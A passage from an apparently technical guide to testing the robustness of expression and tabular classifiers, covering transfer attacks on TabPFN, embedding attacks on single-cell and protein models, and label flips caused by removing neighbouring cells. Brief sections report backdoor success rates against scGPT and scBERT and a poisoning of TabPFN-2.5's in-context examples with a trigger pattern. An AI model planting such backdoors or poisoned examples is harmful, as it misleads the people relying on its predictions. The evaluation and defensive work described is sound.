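For an expression classifier, the same procedure needs only its output probabilities and a supply of profiles. If the attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the stand-in's gradient may point in the wrong direction. High agreement on unaltered profiles doesn't show which explanation is right, because two models can agree on every real cell and still respond differently to the unusual profiles that PGD creates. Agreement is therefore worth measuring on the altered profiles too.

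### Examples borrowed from other models

A transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on an independently trained model, rather than on one trained to imitate the target. Its success depends heavily on the source model, so an analyst should try several. Djilani and colleagues attacked a random forest that screens loan applications. A genetic search run directly on the forest lowered its accuracy on the class under attack from 64.6% to 27.5%. Examples made on a neural network called VIME lowered it to 6.5%, but those made on another network, STG, left it at 55.4%. On phishing websites, the direct search did better than any of the transferred examples.

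Transfer can also expose misleading gradients in a differentiable model, which PGD can attack directly but with results that can be deceptive. One such model is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of synthetic tables. For a new task, it receives labelled rows together with the row to classify, and it predicts that row's label without further training.

Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, compared TabPFN V2.0 with logistic regression and a linear SVM on 142 test samples of breast tumours. Each sample had 30 standardised measurements, none of them gene expression. The last two columns show how many adversarial examples made on each linear model also fooled TabPFN:

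| ε | Direct PGD successes on TabPFN | From logistic regression | From the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 of 39 | 45 of 49 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 91 of 94 | 96 of 101 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 of 122 | 120 of 128 |
| 1 | 56 | 129 of 133 | 129 of 134 |

Under direct PGD at ε = 0.5, TabPFN appeared about four times as robust as the SVM, but it misclassified 96 of the adversarial examples generated against the SVM. TabPFN had misclassified only about three samples before any attack, so few of those 96 errors already existed. The direct attack used 20 steps and ten restarts, which would be reasonable for an ordinary network.

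The pattern does not hold on every dataset. In a test with the faster FGSM attack, at least 96% of adversarial examples made on the linear models transferred to TabPFN on a table of spam emails. On a table of radar signals, only 31 to 46% transferred at ε = 0.25, although the share rose at larger ε.

This matters for expression data because tabular foundation models are starting to handle it. TabPFN V2.0 is recommended for at most 500 features, but *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) extends the approach to TCGA tables that combine expression with other molecular data and have up to 60,000 features. *TabOmics* (2026) presents another model for such wide tables. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists a study that used TabPFN to match the expression profiles of cell lines to kidney cell types. Direct PGD on such models could be slow, since Scholten found that attack time grew roughly in proportion to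 the number of features. A linear classifier trained on the same genes can quickly provide adversarial examples for a first transfer test.

### Single-cell and protein models

Single-cell foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT take a profile as a set of tokens, each standing for a gene or an expression level. The first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. PGD cannot change one token into another in small steps, but it can perturb the embeddings because the later layers are all differentiable.

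An embedding attack that succeeds shows that the later layers are sensitive to small changes in their input. It does not show that any expression profile could cause the error, because the perturbed embedding may lie between those of two expression levels and match neither. To obtain a real profile, the analyst can restrict the attack to moves between existing bins. If a gene is in bin b and g is the gradient at its embedding e, moving it up one bin changes the loss by approximately

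g · (e₍b+1₎ − e₍b₎)

The analyst applies the most damaging moves, runs the whole model on the new bins, and repeats. The approximation can be poor if neighbouring bins have very different embeddings, but the analyst checks the actual prediction in the final run.

The same caution applies to attacks on protein language models, which take amino-acid sequences as input. Besides testing FGSM on these models' embeddings, *SafeGenes* tested soft prompts, which are adjustable vectors that steer a model but do not correspond to any amino acids. A successful soft prompt therefore does not by itself identify a mutation that would mislead the model.

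Published attacks on single-cell foundation models have mostly used backdoors, the threat that *OmicsDefense* addressed in 2026. Feng and colleagues reported backdoor success rates of 98.6% for scGPT and 98.7% for scBERT on a dataset of myeloid cells from several cancers. These results do not measure how far a profile must change to mislead a model trained on clean data, so they cannot replace a PGD test.

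### Labels that depend on other cells

Many annotation programs first classify each cell separately and then adjust its label to agree with similar cells. This corrects isolated mistakes, but a cell's label can also change while its expression profile stays the same. *CohortHijack* (Vashagh and Vashagh, August 2026) tested this by removing other cells from the dataset.

Their main pipeline averages a cell's own class probabilities with those of its 25 nearest neighbours. Suppose a cell's own probabilities are 0.45 for type A and 0.55 for type B, and its neighbours average 0.60 and 0.40. The combined probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, so the label is A. If an attacker removes a few neighbours of type A, cells slightly further away take their place. If this brings the neighbours' average to 0.50 for each type, the combined probabilities become 0.475 and 0.525, and the label changes to B.

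The researchers chose cells that the pipeline had labelled correctly but with relatively low confidence. On Paul15, a dataset of developing mouse blood cells, removing 5% of the other cells at random changed 1.6% of these labels when the base classifier was a linear SVM. Removing cells with the same label as the target changed 17.4%. A search for the most damaging removals changed 24.3%, and its successful attacks typically removed 0.64% of the cells. The effect was weaker on blood cells from a healthy donor, whose types are more distinct. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned off the influence of neighbours.

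Another test used CellTypist, an established annotation program that can adjust labels by majority vote within clusters. Among 30 cells whose individual and majority labels disagreed, randomly removing 1% of the other cells changed the majority label in 27% of trials. Removing the nearest 1% changed it for 47% of the cells. For cells whose two labels had agreed, the rates were 4% and 3%, respectively. The individual labels never changed in 840 evaluations. These rates describe small, deliberately chosen groups, not typical cells, but the random removals show that routine quality filtering could change some labels without an attacker.

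PGD on one profile cannot detect this weakness, because it holds all the other cells fixed. A program could keep a profile's label the same under every perturbation within the budget and still change it when 12 other cells are removed. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest repeating the annotation on several subsamples and reporting how often each label changes, with the individual and adjusted labels listed separately.

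Tabular foundation models depend on other rows too, because they read labelled examples each time they make a prediction. Nassiri and colleagues added a distinctive pattern and a false "benign" label to ten of the 2,000 examples given to TabPFN-2.5. The model then classified 95.9% of malicious records with the same pattern as benign. By contrast, choosing up to 20% of the examples from genuine, correctly labelled rows near the class boundary did not systematically reduce accuracy. That experiment measured accuracy over a whole test set, whereas the cell-removal attacks tried to change the label of one chosen row.
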